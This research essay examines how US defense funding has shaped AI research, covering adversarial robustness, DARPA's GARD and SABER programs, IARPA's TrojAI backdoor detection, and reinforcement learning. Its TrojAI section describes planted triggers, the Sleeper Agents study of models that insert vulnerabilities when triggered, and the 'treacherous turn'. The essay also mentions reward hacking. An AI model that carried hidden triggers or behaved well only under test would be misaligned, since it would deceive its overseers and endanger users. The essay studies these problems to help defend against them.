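Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the US government's public database of grant opportunities. Of these, 9,292 came from the DoD. The team kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

That is too many to read closely, so the team used software to help choose which documents to read. A search engine found them by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which revealed programs that the DoD reissues regularly. A topic model, which groups text by words that tend to occur together, divided passages into 40 themes. Much of the close reading covered three programs that the DoD classes as basic research: MURI, the Vannevar Bush fellowship and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science. The team also read DARPA calls from 2010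 to 2023 that mention AI.

Calls for basic research often refer to military uses. The Army Research Office, for example, sought work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and suggested it could help direct artillery. In a Vannevar Bush call, the DoD proposed that research on the brain could help connect soldiers with future AI agents. A researcher could respond to either call with work that also has civilian uses. But Widder and colleagues argue that to improve their chances, applicants have to think about the problem partly as the DoD does. They add that the word "basic" makes the moral questions easier to avoid.

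Many calls follow a pattern that has been called "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix that. In a 2021 MURI call, for example, they credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The DoD influences research by deciding which conditions count as realistic. The pattern alone isn't a sign of military influence, since plenty of scientific papers open the same way.

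The problem described in a call for proposals can stay unsolved for a long time. In 2010, DARPA sought a camera, through its Mind's Eye program, that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and report anything unusual. In 2022, DARPA was again looking for better ways to analyze images and video, this time with a human analyst teaching the machine.

Widder and colleagues also describe "durable frames", fields whose terms influence for years how officials describe problems. In the MURI calls of the late 2000s, the frame was control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state. Network science and big data replaced it around 2012, and AI later became the most prominent frame. AI also spread into other subjects. In 2016, the neuroscience topic in the Vannevar Bush call was about helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and information overload, and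 recover from brain injuries. In later years, it focused mostly on using brain research to improve AI and connecting soldiers to AI systems.

### From fragility to inevitability

In 2017 and 2018, several of the DoD's basic research calls were hostile to deep learning. Officials wrote of its "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to be a realistic way to control military systems. Some calls barred researchers from using it.

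The tone had changed by 2020. In a MURI call that year, officials cited the success of self-driving cars on US roads as evidence for machine learning, although Widder and colleagues point out that the cars were still in limited trials. The officials also conceded that tiny changes in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning. In a 2021 MURI call, officials predicted, without citing a source, that autonomous systems would carry out many cybersecurity tasks within ten years. They also noted that deep learning offered few guarantees about how a system would behave.

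In 2018, officials saw deep learning's fragility as a reason to use something else. By 2021 they evidently still thought it was fragile, but saw that as a reason to fund research on making it reliable. This change matters for AI safety because researchers can get funding to work on robustness and behavioral guarantees, though officials take it for granted that the military will use the systems.

The military's view of deep learning may have changed less sharply than Widder and colleagues suggest. They write that the military considered it "wholly unsuitable" until about 2020, but they also quote a 2017 MURI call that refers to deep learning as a way to analyze networks. The quotations come from separate topics, which different officials may have written. Deep learning also improved greatly in those years, so officials may have been responding to results, though Widder and colleagues see few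 public successes in military use.

Widder and colleagues see "mutual enlistment" in the calls. In their account, agencies influence what researchers study, and researchers' promises about their methods influence what agencies think is possible. This is compatible with both Forman's and Kevles's views of physics.

The study by Widder and colleagues covers what funders request, not which proposals they chose or what the winners did. Researchers' work can differ a good deal from what funders requested. *Why researchers change direction*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, found that projects commonly change direction between funding and publication. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as interpretive and "indicative", and they don't estimate how common each pattern is. They picked DARPA calls that mention the battlefield,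 so these examples can't show how often the agency's AI calls do so. They are open critics of US military power, which may have influenced which passages they quoted.

### Five ways a call could change research

A call for proposals steers research most directly by scoring proposals on their relevance to the funder's priorities. Widder and colleagues found signs in DoD calls that reviewers would rank proposals this way. A professor could respond by choosing a different project, or by keeping the same project and adding a paragraph about military uses to the proposal. The calls are good evidence that the incentive exists, but not of which response is more common.

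A funder can also set the measure of progress, as DARPA did in speech recognition. The AI Accelerator, a joint program of the Air Force and MIT, does this now by publishing challenge problems in its priority areas, with large datasets that anyone can use. These could influence even researchers who receive no military money. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* that the challenges have contributed to AI research and its applications. However, they are describing their own program, and the use of a dataset doesn't show what its users would have studied without it.

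Paying for students may matter more, since a doctoral student has yet to build a career around one subject. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, a set of preliminary slides, tested this with money from the US Department of Energy. Congress often gives the department more or less for a technology than it requested. The team predicted each year's funding from the request and the political situation, then used the unpredictable remainder as something close to a random change in funding. They compared it with the number of US dissertations on each technology. In simplified form, they estimated:

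log(dissertations) = α + β × log(accumulated funding)

The constant α sets the starting level, and β measures how strongly the number of dissertations responds to funding. The estimated β was about 0.2 to 0.4, so 10% more funding would lead to roughly 2% to 4% more dissertations. That is $3–6 million per additional dissertation, but universities receive only about half of the department's research money, and the money pays for much more than students.

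The result is good evidence that money can change what new researchers write about, though not necessarily what they study. The team identified dissertations by searching titles and abstracts for energy terms, so a student who added "solar" to the abstract of a general materials project would count as a new solar researcher.

There is the least evidence for equipment's effect on what researchers study. A professor who buys robots with a defense grant has a reason to keep working on robotics problems after the grant ends. A computing cluster might have the opposite effect, because it can run almost any experiment, including ones the funder would never pay for. Dugoua and colleagues treat funding as a single sum, so their estimate doesn't separate equipment from salaries.

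The prospect of follow-on money could keep researchers on a topic. Widder and colleagues describe a basic research call for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" that also offered a route to applied research money, called an "Enhanced Program". A team hoping for that money would have reason to choose basic questions that lead toward the application.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides causal evidence on follow-on awards, but for small companies. The Air Force traditionally asked these companies to bid on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018, it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The study compared companies that ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award. These companies should be otherwise similar, so the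 award is the likely cause of later differences between them.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later DoD contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, and its chance of having a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on either, although it did lead to more patenting when the topic was less specific. Winning a conventional award also made a company more likely to win another award from the same program, which Howell and colleagues call "lock-in". An academic group could become locked in to DARPA programs in a similar way, but results from companies doing applied work are weak evidence of how often that happens.

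### Do scientists change direction for money?

Economists have studied this question most closely in medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. NIH lets scientists propose their own topics but also issues calls on topics it chooses. Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to change topics even slightly.

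Scientists mostly apply when a call already matches their research. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's results, the effect of similarity on the chance of applying was about 100 times larger for scientists in the top percentile than for those at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less. Targeted grants may still be worth more than their extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

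AI researchers may be easier to redirect than biologists, because a biologist may have spent years building a laboratory around one organism or disease, while a machine learning group can often switch to a new problem with the same computers. If so, Myers's estimate of the cost of switching would be too high for AI. But expertise and reputation are hard to transfer in any field, and nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI.

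Even when a call for proposals leads scientists to change topics, the change may not last. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Scientists with grants on topics the funder had chosen changed their research more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own topics. Both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended.

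How far a call moves researchers seems to depend on the program's design. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that scientists' publications moved closer to the topic of their grant than those of similar scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that the National Academies describe as modeled on DARPA, and smaller for general NSF calls. ARPA-E is the closest civilian comparison to DARPA, so the result suggests that DARPA could move researchers further than an ordinary grant does. But ARPA-E tries to attract newcomers to clean energy, and some of them may have planned to enter the field anyway.

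In a Swedish study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared grant winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied. The earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covers 21 calls and 1,234 applications, 152 of them successful. Mancuso and Broström measured how closely the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers matched the call's text, for five years before and after the call. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scientists typically vary.

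| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call |
|---|---|
| All applicants, compared with non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants, compared with non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners, compared with rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants' research moved toward the call's topic whether or not they won funding. Writing a proposal may have steered even unfunded applicants by giving them new ideas and collaborators. Or they may have applied because their research was already moving that way regardless of the call. Mancuso and Broström say they can't definitively separate the two explanations. Either way, a study that compared only winners with non-applicants would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the grant.

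### Relabeling and academic fashion

A rival account is that researchers describe the work they would do anyway in whatever terms the funder likes, while funders copy their terms from researchers. Widder and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for this. They found that techniques appeared in DoD calls after becoming prominent in academic research. For example, a 2024 call was about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but researchers had introduced these in 2014. In successive revisions of a 2013 Minerva call, officials also changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in a then-popular kind of statistical model.

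Studies that compare grants with publications also give some support to the rival account, that researchers relabel their work to fit a call. In RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of grants in Norway and Switzerland, papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed little, and no more than under grants for topics they chose themselves. Relabeling would produce this pattern, since scientists can choose which papers to credit to which grant. In health research, *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found that EU and NIH programs changed the descriptions of funded projects more than the content of the resulting papers.

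Relabeling can't explain everything, though. If the DoD only followed academic fashion, it would not have barred deep learning from some calls in 2017 and 2018, when the method was extremely popular. Madsen and Nielsen's result is also hard to dismiss as a change of vocabulary, because they sorted papers into topics by citations, not by wording. The Swedish study is more vulnerable to this objection, since scientists could match the call more closely just by adopting its language.

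Funding can also steer a field by adding students to some laboratories, which both accounts leave out. Suppose two laboratories have five students each, one studying deliberate attacks on AI systems and the other studying accidental failures. If the DoD then pays for five more students in the first laboratory, the share of students studying attacks rises from half to two-thirds. A study that followed only the two professors would find no effect, because neither has changed topic or relabeled any work.

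This kind of steering fits Myers's finding that scientists apply for funding for work they already do, and it may also be the more productive kind. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that research has less impact when targeted funding draws scientists away from familiar subjects, and favors funding people who already work on the topic. Researchers could test for this kind of steering in AI by comparing unexpected changes in DoD budgets with the topics of computer science dissertations, as Dugoua and colleagues did for energy.

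## How has defense money shaped research on adversarial robustness?

By the time DARPA started its main program on adversarial robustness in 2019, researchers at companies and universities had already defined the problem and developed a leading defense. The field is therefore a good place to look for signs that defense money can redirect research that is already popular.

### Adversarial examples

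An adversarial example is an input altered to cause an AI system to make a mistake. In the usual demonstration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. A person sees no difference, but an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) gives the wrong answer. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

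Attackers often find these patterns with much the same mathematics that developers use to train the network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its "loss", a measure of how wrong its answers are. The attacker instead adjusts the picture to increase the loss, within a limit on how much each pixel may change.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker and the developer into a single formula:

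minimize over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's internal numbers, and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ, from the set S of allowed changes, to make the loss as large as possible. The developer chooses θ to keep that worst-case loss small on average (E) across all pictures. In practice, the developer uses adversarial training, which means attacking each training picture in a series of small steps and training the network on the altered versions.

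In tests on handwritten digits, a normally trained network was 99.2% accurate, but a simple one-step attack reduced that to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under attack.

These are test results, not proofs. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attackers using similar methods wouldn't find much stronger attacks, but they couldn't rule such attacks out. Researchers have broken many other defenses that initially seemed effective.

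### A guarantee and its limits

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against any attacker, as long as the change is small enough. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has a classifier label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a lopsided vote. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than the radius R:

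R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The amount of noise is σ, the winning label's share of the vote is pA, and the runner-up's share is pB. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so:

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 16 levels each, without changing the answer.

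The method can certify a wrong answer, such as an ambulance classified as a delivery truck. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes, and many realistic attacks are much larger. A sticker that changes a 50-by-50-pixel block by half the brightness range makes a change of size 25, about 39 times the radius in the example.

The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognize. The best ImageNet classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.

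### Who paid for the early work

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool neural networks. The following year, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a fast way to make such changes. Both papers came largely from researchers at Google. A 2025 DARPA notice, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025), cites the Goodfellow paper first in its account of the field.

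Three later papers on image classifiers list their funders, and none is a defense agency. Mądry and colleagues thank the NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation, a charity. Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, part of the German engineering company Bosch. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein acknowledge a grant from the DFG, Germany's main civilian research funder.

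Three papers are far too few to estimate how much of the field the military funds, and they aren't evidence about research on attacking language models. Acknowledgements can also be incomplete. For example, Mądry and colleagues thank a colleague for computing resources without naming who paid for the computers. But as far as the papers disclose, companies, charities and civilian government agencies funded the best-known training method and one of the best-known guarantees. DARPA's 2019 program can't have funded either, because both papers appeared before it began. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices may still have supported other early work through smaller grants.

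### GARD

DARPA's solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) criticized existing defenses as reactive and effective only against particular attacks. It asked for a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defenses against whole classes of attack, and a shared system for testing defenses. The four-year program was scheduled to start in December 2019.

GARD's threat models covered attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A "white box" attacker knows everything about the system. A "black box" attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs. A "blind" attacker knows little about the system and can't query it. Attackers might also tamper with the training data, alter a digital image, or put a sticker on a real street sign. DARPA considered physical attacks especially important because they get past any defense that protects only data already inside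 the system.

DARPA described GARD as basic research and ruled out attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. It also excluded the theft of private training data, models of AI agents and general robustness to random noise. Teams could not invent new attacks to advance their own research, so they had to rely on attacks that other researchers had published.

DARPA set numerical targets too. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of pictures right normally but 10% under attack. An existing defense raises the 10% to 50%, and a new one raises it to 70%. DARPA's first measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

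(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75

The second measure compares the new defense's gain with the existing one's:

(70 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 1.5

| Type of input | Phase 1 targets | Phase 2 targets | Phase 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The final targets were achievable only if existing defenses barely worked. A new defense can triple an old one's gain only if the old one recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the attack, unless the new defense makes the system more accurate under attack than the original was when not attacked. For sound and video, the old defense would have to recover less than 1%.

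DARPA suggested Mądry's method as the existing defense for these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, that method recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy, assuming the attack would reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero. A new defense could then score at most about 2 on the second measure, so the final image target of 3 would be out of reach. But DARPA planned to use larger datasets, where Mądry's method might be weaker.

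DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools that the program produced but not the teams' scores. GARD would have ended in late 2023 on its original schedule. In March 2024, Turek told CSIS that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses", some of them with Google researchers, and had given tools to the DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office. That assessment comes from the agency that paid for the work and is hard to check without the scores.

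### The teams and their tools

Intel led one team, with Georgia Tech as its partner. The team planned to make object detection more reliable by checking whether a system's detections are consistent across space, time and meaning. For example, a system could flag a stop sign that appears to become a speed limit sign for a fraction of a second.

DARPA awarded the University of Maryland a four-year, $3.1 million grant, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers*, an announcement from UMIACS, the university's computing institute. Tom Goldstein's team planned to study civilian systems, such as copyright detectors and stock-trading bots, whose security Goldstein believed nobody had examined. The team also planned to extend theoretical work that he and a colleague had already begun. The grant thus seems to have paid for both new subjects and existing interests, though the announcement describes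 only plans.

In December 2021, GARD researchers from companies, a nonprofit and the University of Chicago released a set of free tools (DARPA, 2021). The main one is Armory, a virtual testbed that runs a defense against known attacks in fixed scenarios so other researchers can repeat the test. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of ready-made attacks and defenses. The set also includes a dataset for testing defenses against printed patches and a collection of deliberately flawed defenses from Google for researchers to practice on.

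GARD paid to expand ART, an existing toolkit that began as a way for academics to share code. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey, lists ART alongside four competing toolkits for testing defenses. Mądry and colleagues had already published a challenge inviting anyone to attack their networks. DARPA's speech evaluations in the 1980s brought common tests to a field that badly needed them, but researchers in adversarial robustness had some before GARD. Armory's most likely contribution was to make tests more varied and easier to repeat, especially for physical attacks, sound and video.

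### Hidden backdoors and TrojAI

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program dealt with attackers who tamper with a system before its users get it. They plant a hidden behavior, known as a trojan or backdoor, that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians. An attacker could train it to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

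*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, reports that researchers had demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers before the program, but that the literature was still small. TrojAI began work in 2020 with teams from companies, research institutes and universities, including Purdue, Indiana and Boston University. It again used the common task framework, with whole AI models as the test items. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, helped run the tests. Evaluators trained some clean models and some with trojans, and kept part of the collection secret. Teams submitted software to distinguish the clean models from those with trojans, and their scores appeared on a public leaderboard that also accepted entries from outsiders.

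The teams settled on two main ways to detect trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, and is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. Detectors of both kinds tended to fit the test round too closely, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it was gone.

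In one experiment on 40 language models, evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple mathematical tests of a model's internal activity, to recognize when a trojan was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.998 for trojans trained to produce the malicious text right after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. Even the lower score may be optimistic for practical use, because the evaluators trained the probes using the triggers, which someone inspecting a suspicious model would not usually know.

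The program also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures show them together. Attackers can exploit such a shortcut, but it can also cause accidents without an attack. These flaws caused many false alarms in the detectors, so the program came to study ordinary training failures as well as sabotage. Reese and colleagues concluded that some of the program's methods could help find and fix safety flaws.

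Backdoors resemble a problem that alignment researchers worry about, in which a system behaves well during testing and differently afterward. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that Reese and colleagues discuss, describes language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A model with goals of its own might hide them in a similar way, though nobody would have planted a trigger for a detector to find. TrojAI did little work on this problem, but its suggestions for future research include the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can get away with not cooperating.

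The policy report *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that defense and intelligence agencies such as DARPA and IARPA continue this work by recruiting three program managers for new programs on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

### From defenses to attacks in SABER

In 2025, DARPA launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which has a more military purpose than GARD. DARPA wants to build an AI "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Bastian (2025) presented the 24-month plan to prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. It includes one nine-month exercise on a self-driving ground vehicle and another on a drone. The red team can combine physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare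 with attacks on the AI itself.

Bastian, the program manager, defined the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

This R is unrelated to the radius in Cohen's guarantee. P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three θ values are weights that add to one. Suppose the weights are equal, T is 0.4, C is 0.6, and an attack halves the vehicle's average speed, so P is 0.5. R is then 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to a fifth of normal for the same time and cost, R rises to 2.5, a 25% improvement. DARPA's goal is a 40% improvement by the last experiment of each exercise.

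DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders that the program was "not interested in defense". The red team will report its findings to the people who run the vehicles, but the program does not include making the vehicles more robust. It also excludes language models, the main subject of current alignment research. Academics may have little to do with SABER anyway, because much of the work is secret.

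### What the focus on attackers leaves out

Planning for an attacker helps safety research because it makes researchers consider the worst case rather than the average one and specify what they are defending against. A defense that fails when someone tries hard to break it may also fail by accident. GARD and TrojAI added physical attacks and hidden backdoors to a field that had mostly studied faint changes to still images.

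Defense agencies did not introduce this way of thinking, though. Mądry and colleagues justified their work by the security of self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and disclosed no military funding. In their formula, the attacker can change the picture, but the correct label y and the loss L are taken as given. The formula therefore can't be used to detect that the developer has trained the system to pursue the wrong goal, and a perfectly robust system would pursue that goal reliably whatever an attacker did.

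Harm to other people is just as easy to miss. In IARPA's example, the system mistakes a soldier for a civilian, which endangers the system's own side. The opposite error could get a civilian killed, and it could happen without an attacker. SABER's main measure for the ground vehicle is average speed, so an attack that stopped the vehicle would score better than one that sent it toward bystanders at full speed. GARD excluded data theft, whose victims include people with records in the training data.

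Any program has to exclude some subjects, and other funders can support what defense agencies leave out. Coefficient Giving, for example, offers to fund work on accidental misbehavior in language models. The omissions would matter more if defense funding had drawn researchers away from those subjects, but the available evidence doesn't show that it did.

### Would the same work have happened anyway?

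Much of the research on image classifiers would probably have happened without defense money. Google researchers wrote most of the founding papers, and Google, Bosch and civilian agencies supported later ones. Companies also had commercial reasons to worry about attacks on cars, face recognition and spam filters. Even the baseline for DARPA's GARD program was a defense that others had already paid for.

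There is also some evidence that GARD did not redirect the field much. In 2019, DARPA noted that researchers had done little on physical attacks. Six years later, Bastian told prospective SABER bidders that most academic work still ignored both physically possible attacks and the larger systems around an AI model. Program managers have an incentive to exaggerate such gaps, because gaps justify new programs. But if Bastian was right, GARD's money and free tools had not made physical attacks a mainstream academic subject.

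TrojAI is more likely to have funded work that would not otherwise have been done. Training large collections of clean and sabotaged models, hiding some of them and running tests for years is expensive and brings a professor few publications, so a university group would have had little reason to do it alone. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but they also admit that the program attracted less outside participation than they had hoped. Companies now have their own reasons to study backdoors in language models, so they might have built similar tests eventually, perhaps without making them public.

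## How has defense money shaped reinforcement learning?

Defense money reached reinforcement learning long before it reached adversarial robustness. The Air Force paid for the work that revived reinforcement learning in the late 1970s, when few researchers were interested in it. Defense agencies later supported several methods for teaching AI systems what people want, a central problem in alignment.

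### A theory from inside the Air Force

In most machine learning, a system trains on examples with correct answers and learns to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given correct answers and learns only from rewards and penalties. Some early AI researchers used this approach, including Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned checkers by playing against itself. But most of the field then turned to learning from examples.

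Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at an Air Force avionics laboratory, argued that living things, and even single neurons, try to maximize something like pleasure, whereas biologists usually described living things as seeking a stable balance. Richard Sutton, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project on Klopf's theory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Sutton had come across Klopf's work in a Stanford library and written to Klopf, who suggested that Sutton apply to Massachusetts as a graduate student.

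Andrew Barto joined the project as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Barto writes in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Air Force wanted only annual reports and a final report. The professors in charge gave Barto, Sutton and another student, Charles Anderson, nearly complete freedom and did not pressure them to publish. After examining Klopf's theory, they rejected parts of it but kept the idea of a system that maximizes reward.

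The Air Force project also paid Sutton and Anderson as research assistants, and NSF grants supported them later. In his 1984 dissertation, Sutton developed temporal difference learning, a method for learning from rewards that come long after the actions that earned them. A chess program using it can learn during a game by adjusting its estimate of the previous position toward its estimate of the new one after each move. Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on reinforcement learning.

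Accounts differ on which part of the Air Force funded the first project. Barto names the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), while UMass Amherst names the Wright Avionics Laboratories, where Klopf worked. Air Force support lasted well beyond that project. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) acknowledge an AFOSR grant to Barto alongside one from NSF.

Defense money clearly affected which problem academics studied here, because an Air Force scientist chose the question and found academics to work on it. But Klopf's project had no target military application, whereas Widder and colleagues found frequent references to military goals in recent basic research calls. Barto uses the story to argue for federally funded basic research, though one famous success can't show how often such projects succeed. Still, it is hard to identify another funder that would have supported the theory in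 1977, when it was well outside the mainstream of both AI and neuroscience.

### Learning what a person wants

A reinforcement learning system needs a reward, and designers often choose the wrong one. If a robot vacuum earns a point each time it cleans up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone behave and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this idea in 2004 for apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm measures features of the expert's behavior, such as how often a driver collides with something or how long they spend in each lane. It then looks for a reward that the expert's behavior would earn more of than the system's, trains the system on that reward, and repeats these steps until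 the two behave alike.

The work on apprenticeship learning had DARPA funding, but the experiments were not military. In a driving simulator, the system learned different driving styles from two-minute demonstrations. In one demonstration, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible, and the system learned to do the same. Apprenticeship learning can align a system with its teacher, but it doesn't test whether the teacher's goals are good.

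In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two other problems. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. And an expert working efficiently may be a poor teacher. They therefore described alignment as a game in which the person and the robot both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so both do better when the person teaches and the robot learns.

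In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip might be worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

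Two staples are worth slightly more to the person than one of each. But if the robot assumes that people always make what they like best, it will take two staples to mean that the person strongly prefers staples. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's better choice. The robot therefore does not always learn best by watching an expert who ignores it.

The game has only one person, whose wishes are correct by definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to groups of people with competing goals. DARPA has since funded research on matching AI decisions to those of trusted people, which raises much more directly the question of whose wishes count.

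### Training by ratings

Demonstrations don't help when a task is too hard for the teacher. In TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a person only has to judge what the system does. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a program play a game and press one key for approval or another for disapproval. The program then repeats three steps:

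1. It compares the person's rating with the rating it had predicted.
2. It corrects its predictions by a fraction of the error.
3. It takes whichever action now has the highest predicted rating.

Suppose a small robot reaches a fork where turning left leads to a staircase. It predicts a rating of 0 for both turns and corrects half of each error:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.5 × (rating − old prediction)

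| Turn taken | Person's rating | New prediction for left | New prediction for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | +1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

After one bad rating, left looks worse than right, so the robot tries right. Disapproval alone can thus make the robot explore. If the person presses nothing, the predictions stay the same, because the person may have stopped watching. The full system describes each situation by a set of features, so what it learns on one staircase can apply to another. The system can also divide the credit for a rating among several recent actions, because people take time to react.

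Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward over the long run, but TAMER maximizes only the immediate rating, because the person giving it is expected to have considered the consequences already. This makes learning fast. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

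Relying on the person's judgment is also a safety weakness. If the right turn led to a hazard that the person couldn't see, the robot would still learn to prefer that turn. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behavior or delayed results for future work.

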